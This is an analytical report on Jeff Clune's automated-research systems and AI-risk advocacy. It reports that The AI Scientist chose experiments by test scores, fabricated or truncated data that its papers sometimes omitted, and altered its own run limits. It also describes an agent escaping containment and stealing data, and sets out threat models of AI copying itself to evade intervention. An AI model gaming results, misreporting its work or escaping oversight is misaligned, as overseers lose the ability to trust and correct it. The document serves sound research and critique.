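In April 2025, Yamada, Lange and colleagues addressed some of these weaknesses in *The AI Scientist-v2*. They cite the evaluation by Beel and colleagues but do not answer its findings directly. The main change is that people no longer write a template. The new version starts from a broad topic and searches the literature while drafting ideas that resemble short grant proposals. It then writes its own starting code and can download public datasets.

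The first version ran experiments one after another, each building on the last. Version 2 searches a tree in which each node is an experiment, with its code, results and figures. The system runs the code, and a model that can interpret images checks the figures. If the code crashes or a figure is faulty, the system marks the node as buggy. It then extends several nodes at once. Sometimes it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising working node, based on its scores, training behaviour and plots, and the system tries to improve it.

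The search has four stages. The system gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes or changes parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best node from each stage becomes the starting point of the next, and the system repeats the best experiments with different random seeds.

Yamada and colleagues cite open-endedness research as an inspiration, but their search keeps fewer stepping stones than the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. It carries only one node into the next stage, so it discards any weaker experiment that might have led to something better.

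### The workshop test

The team submitted three papers generated by version 2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025 called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which focused on negative and unexpected results in deep learning. ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test, and UBC's research ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

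One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33. This was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put the paper in roughly the top 45 percent of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew the paper, as they had agreed beforehand, because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had settled on standards for AI-generated work. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance.

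The successful paper tested whether neural networks would handle new combinations of familiar parts better if a penalty discouraged their internal representations from changing much from one step to the next. The penalty did not significantly improve results on artificial arithmetic problems and sometimes made training worse. The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of the idea and more varied experiments.

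The team found more serious problems in its own review. About 57 percent of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. The paper was unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and its interpretation of one figure was wrong. Yamada and colleagues considered the paper a borderline accept for the workshop. They concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

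People wrote none of the code or text, but they chose what to submit. The system produced about 40 ideas. The researchers picked three, ran each several times, and submitted the best paper from each. They wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, so the test does not show how often it would do so. The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two out of three typical submissions would have been accepted, but only one of the system's three hand-picked papers was.

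Later in 2025, the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, accepted a paper by Zochi, another company's system. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports that human experts had to verify Zochi's work at three points.

### Newer models and higher scores

For the *Nature* paper, the team ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored the results with the newer automated reviewer. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). On average, papers from recent models came close to the borderline for workshop acceptance. Allowing more experiments per paper also raised the scores, though the averages in that test stayed between about 3 and 4 out of 10.

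Lu and colleagues infer that future versions will be much more capable as the underlying models improve. The upward trend makes this plausible, but it depends entirely on the automated reviewer's scores. If the reviewer gives higher scores for better writing, that could produce the trend, since newer models also write better, though leniency alone would not. The team's only comparison with blind human reviewers covered the three workshop papers, too few to check the trend.

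### Errors that the finished paper conceals

Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer can detect bad research practice from the paper alone. They studied version 2 of The AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which the program must work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

They first offered version 2 a choice of 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty. The share of its choices that came from the easiest level rose from 18 percent to 47 percent when it could see earlier systems' scores. High earlier scores suggest that a dataset is easy, so this preference could make a new method look better than it is.

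In another experiment, they deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 percent of the test examples, so a valid method should score no more than about 80 or 70 percent. They found no sign that version 2 had trained on the test data. But in 5 of 20 runs it used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97 and 100 percent. The finished papers sometimes omitted this change to the data.

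The clearest flaw was in how the system chooses which experiment to pursue or report. Researchers normally hold back test data for a final check, because using it to choose among methods inflates the result. Luo and colleagues had version 2 choose from sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. It chose the best candidate 82 percent of the time. When they reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged, it chose the original best candidate only 31.5 percent of the time. It chose the originally worst candidate, which now had the highest test score, 49 percent of the time.

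Luo and colleagues had to replace the model that writes version 2's code because its provider had retired the original. The replacement may partly explain the made-up datasets. The selection problem more likely comes from the system's design, because the system shows test scores to the model that makes the choice.

They also tried to detect such problems with an AI auditor. It was right 51 percent of the time when given only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code. The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, so its accuracy on naturally occurring flaws may differ. They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. The overlapping data in the workshop paper is a real example of the problem, since the team found it by examining the code.

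The *Nature* paper appeared six months after this study but does not cite it or the evaluation by Beel and colleagues. It acknowledges underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations. Its main text and methods describe no change that would hide test scores from the model that chooses between experiments. The team has released the code for both versions and the data from the workshop experiment, so outsiders can check for such problems.

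### Risks named by the researchers

Both The AI Scientist's builders and its critics worry that cheaply produced papers could overwhelm peer review. The builders also warn that people could use the system to inflate their publication records or take others' ideas without credit, and that it could eliminate scientists' jobs. They want authors to label AI-generated papers and reviews. But anyone can run the published code, so labelling depends on the honesty of the people most tempted to misuse the system. Reviewers who see only the finished paper may also miss serious faults in the research.

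In 2024, Lu and colleagues warned that a more capable version could do direct harm. If it were asked to find interesting biological materials and had access to a laboratory where robots carry out experiments, it might create a dangerous virus or poison before anyone could intervene, even if its operator had not intended this. If it were asked to write interesting software, it might produce malware. The first version sometimes altered its own run limits. The researchers recommended strict isolation, with restricted internet access and storage, and called on the field to prioritise making such systems explore safely.

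### Automated AI research in late 2026

By late 2026, AI agents could do much of the engineering in AI research but still struggled with open-ended questions. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) covered the company's September description of how it was using AI to speed up its research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent, and both overstated their results. In *Can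 AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks would not reveal this weakness, because they use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. The evidence on open-ended work is thin, since these two studies cover only one training method and two papers.

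## Warnings, policy advice and a company building self-improving AI, 2023 to 2026

While his group was building these systems, Clune also signed public warnings about where AI research could lead. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing did not commit anyone to stop building AI; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

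Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern deep learning, had recently begun to warn of the same danger. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, Clune called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap" that had woken up scientists, regulators and the public. He also said that people in this debate rarely change sides.

### From autonomous AI to loss of control

The fullest account of the risks that carries Clune's name is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Science* in May 2024. It argues that society is unprepared for AI that can act and pursue goals on its own. The University of Oxford (2024) said this was the first time that such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for governments. Clune is the twelfth of 25 authors, and the paper does not show who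 wrote which claim, so it is evidence of what he was willing to endorse.

Bengio and colleagues expect careless use of AI to worsen injustice and instability, and to help criminals, terrorists and anyone who wants to spy on or manipulate whole populations. They are most concerned about autonomous AI, which companies are trying to build. People had already connected GPT-4, which could not act by itself, to web browsers, other software and chemistry experiments.

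An autonomous system may end up with a goal its developers never wanted. Somebody could give it a harmful goal on purpose, or it could develop one by accident, because the reward used in training usually fails to capture everything the developers intended and the system will meet situations its training data did not cover. To reach such a goal, the system might gain money, influence and human trust, and copy itself to other servers to avoid human intervention. Computer worms have spread across networks for decades, and people have never fully worked out how to control them. A system that was also good at hacking, persuasion and planning might be impossible to stop.

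People could also lose control without any plotting by the AI. Once AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies that insist on checking its decisions may fall behind those that don't, and would then hand over one important role after another. Bengio and colleagues think an unchecked advance of this kind could end in human extinction.

They give no probabilities for these steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first step, from an imperfect reward to unwanted behaviour, has the most support. Clune helped collect examples in 2018. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel from Clune's group, describes 26 more cases of surprising AI behaviour, some brilliant and others cheating. In one, a program playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation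 models have not solved such problems and can make them worse. They mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so most of the cases arose in ordinary research. But they chose cases that were surprising, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

Escape from human control was largely hypothetical in 2023. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) describes a limited real example that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. An agent running on two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet, hacked into another AI company and stole data. No one noticed for several days. This is far from the irreversible loss of control described in the *Science* paper, but it shows that an agent can get past its developer's containment.

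### What the *Science* paper asked for

Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to set up expert oversight bodies that could act quickly, and to give outside auditors deep access to the most powerful models from the start of development. Their proposal would keep low-risk academic research free of heavy rules.

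Since nobody knew when dangerous abilities would appear, they proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. People who disagreed about timing could accept the same rules. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development and, if necessary, halt it. Until such laws existed, the leading companies would publish "if-then" commitments stating which safety measures they would take if their systems showed particular dangerous abilities.

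A rule that takes effect when an AI system reaches a certain capability works only if someone detects that capability. Bengio and colleagues admit that tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They therefore call for large safety margins, but do not specify how large.

### Advisory work

Most details of Clune's advisory work come from his CV. In 2023 he spoke privately with Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, about regulating AI, and commented on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and on Canadian safety regulation. He chaired the Vector Institute's AI Trust and Safety Committee from 2024 to 2025. A deputy minister and Yoshua Bengio, the *Science* paper's first author, invited him to join the Canadian government's Responsible and Safe AI Advisory Group, where he has served since 2025. He was also a scientific adviser to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit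 for safer AI, from 2025 to 2026.

The CV does not describe the advice he gave, but it lists support for his safety research, including computing resources worth about 423,000 Canadian dollars from the Center for AI Safety in 2024. He also advised Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025, which the *Science* paper disclosed.

### Recursive Superintelligence

Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence in January 2026 with Richard Socher and others. According to Schlak, it raised more than $650 million in venture capital within a few months. Clune's CV lists headlines reporting a $4.65 billion valuation and backing from the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm GV. The founders want to build an AI that poses its own research questions, solves them and learns from every round, much as Clune proposed in 2019. They have been guarded about exactly how they plan to do this.

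Other researchers disagree sharply about such projects. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the AI-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). He was talking about the large AI companies, but the objection applies equally to Recursive's aim. He argued that AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was calmer. He said that developers had for years used each generation of models to help write the next, and that experiments in having models train and improve new ones had brought only minor gains.

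In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the question for years and tells people worried about safety, "I am one of you." He gives three reasons for doing the work anyway.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risks

Clune thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance, give everyone an almost free personal education and meet human needs without further damage to the planet. He expects massive disruption on the way and wants society to rethink how it shares resources. He considers the technology "likely to be massively net beneficial".

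A critic can accept all these benefits and still object to the timing, because a superintelligence built ten years later could still cure diseases, and nobody can undo an extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures by 22 October 2025, and the count later passed 71,000.

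Clune's essay suggests a reply, because it begins with people who are suffering now. Parents are losing children to leukaemia, and a delay would mean more such deaths. Whether a delay is still justified depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, which a rough calculation can illustrate. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. A very generous assumption is that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. Even then, counting only people alive today, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

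It is uncertain whether a year of extra safety work would achieve that much, and it depends on how people use the time. Clune does not estimate the risk or how much a delay would reduce it, so his claim that the benefits outweigh the risks is a personal judgement and does not show that building superintelligence soon is better than building it later.

### Whether self-improving AI is inevitable

Clune's second reason is that humanity will build self-improving AI whether or not he takes part. He believes the best he can do is help make it safe. He wants people who care about safety to do the work, though he respects those who refuse.

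Like his similar argument in 2019, this one does not settle the date. Founding a company with $650 million adds a competitor, whereas a researcher who joins an existing laboratory may only fill a post that would have gone to someone else. Bengio and colleagues warned that competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety. Investors might have funded a similar company without Clune, which would make his own effect on the race small, but the essay does not make that argument.

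The *Science* paper also recommends that governments be ready to halt dangerous development, which makes sense only if a halt is possible. Clune could consistently believe that governments can delay self-improving AI but never prevent it. Delay would then be an alternative to building it now, but his essay doesn't discuss that option.

The strongest point in Clune's favour is that careless researchers will decide how the technology develops if careful ones stay away. Careful researchers inside the industry can also press governments to act.

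Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports on a University of Cambridge paper from September 2026 by more than 20 researchers. They warn that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", compressing years of progress into months or less, and they want governments to prepare before it starts. The researchers include Hinton and Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan names six of the researchers, and Clune is not among them.

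Besides loss of control, the Cambridge authors fear that AI could outpace society's ability to adapt and weaken the checks on power. They think one developer could eventually run an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers. Careful people at that developer would not solve this problem, because even a perfectly obedient AI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

Clune's argument also depends on Recursive being more careful than its rivals. He promises that the company will "prioritize safety and alignment" and expand that work as needed when the technology becomes more powerful. This promise is vaguer than the measures he endorsed in *Science*. The essay does not specify a share of the budget for safety, a dangerous ability that would make the company stop, or an outsider who would check. The *Science* paper directed its spending target and its request for if-then commitments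 at major companies, and a start-up can fairly say that it is not one yet. Still, it would be easy for Recursive to publish a written commitment to stop under stated conditions.

### Whether open-ended search can make AI safer

The third reason is that open-ended algorithms and recursive self-improvement can themselves help with safety. Clune cites three methods that he or others at Recursive worked on: Automated Capability Discovery; Rainbow Teaming, which generates many different prompts intended to make a model misbehave; and Foundation Model Self-Play, which uses models to invent new strategies. He says such methods find surprising abilities and failures in leading models, so they can help developers understand and automatically patch them.

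Bengio and colleagues expect AI systems to become able to get around defences made by humans, so people will need more powerful defences based on AI. They point out that people must first learn how to make AI safe and aligned before they can build those defences. A self-improving system therefore cannot solve its own safety problem unless somebody has already solved much of it.

This objection is weaker against today's methods. If a search program finds a prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions, people can try the prompt themselves instead of trusting the program. They do have to trust the program when it finds nothing, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an advanced model may behave differently during tests.

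Clune's examples are good evidence for using open-ended search to test AI. They are much weaker evidence that building self-improving AI makes the world safer, because all three methods existed before Recursive did and none required a system that improves itself.

*AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American, makes a more radical criticism. It predicts that AI will become uncontrollable and calls for a halt to development until society has discussed its safety. On this view, better safety tools do harm because they make it easier to continue development. That goes too far if development will continue anyway, because the same systems would be more dangerous if fewer of their faults were found. The criticism is stronger when a company uses safety research to justify building something it could have chosen not to build.

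### How soon it might happen

In 2025 Clune said in CBC's *Will we control AI, or will it control us?* that there was "a non-trivial chance" of superintelligence appearing that year. It did not appear, but he gave no number, so this is weak evidence about his judgement.

He was more precise in July 2026, when he told Schlak that he saw about a 10 percent chance that self-improving AI would exist within two years, and a 50 percent chance within five. That works out to about 5 percent a year until mid-2028 and, if it has not arrived by then, about 18 percent in each of the next three years. There is also an even chance, on his estimate, that it takes more than five years, which is a long time for safety research if people use it well.

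The forecast is hard to check without an agreed definition of recursive self-improvement. Fortune notes that some companies use the term when AI gives any feedback on how to improve a model, while others require full autonomy. By the looser definition, it has already happened. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine, uses a much stricter standard. He told Schlak that the true leap will begin only when AI can handle the physical world as well as a human, after which robots could build more robots.

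Clune compared self-improving AI to image generation ten years earlier, which produced poor pictures at the time but startlingly realistic ones soon after. He thinks solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refinement. Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that AI was still not good enough at evaluating its own results. Yang argued that the process may stop after the first round if a system can't tell whether its latest change is an improvement.

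The comparison with images does not answer Yang's objection, because judging a research result may take weeks of further experiments, while anyone can see whether a picture looks real. Clune's own projects have run into this problem. The AI Scientist chose experiments by their test scores, and its automated reviewer missed serious errors. Recursive picked its first problems partly because it could protect the scoring from gaming. A program can check its own work on such problems, so AI might become much faster and cheaper to train before Yang's objection starts to matter. The objection matters most for the open-ended research that Clune ultimately wants to automate.

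Yang also said that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. But the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Anthropic figures that Stan reports. Fortune explains that in this work, Anthropic's model Claude can complete most of a task from a person's general instruction.
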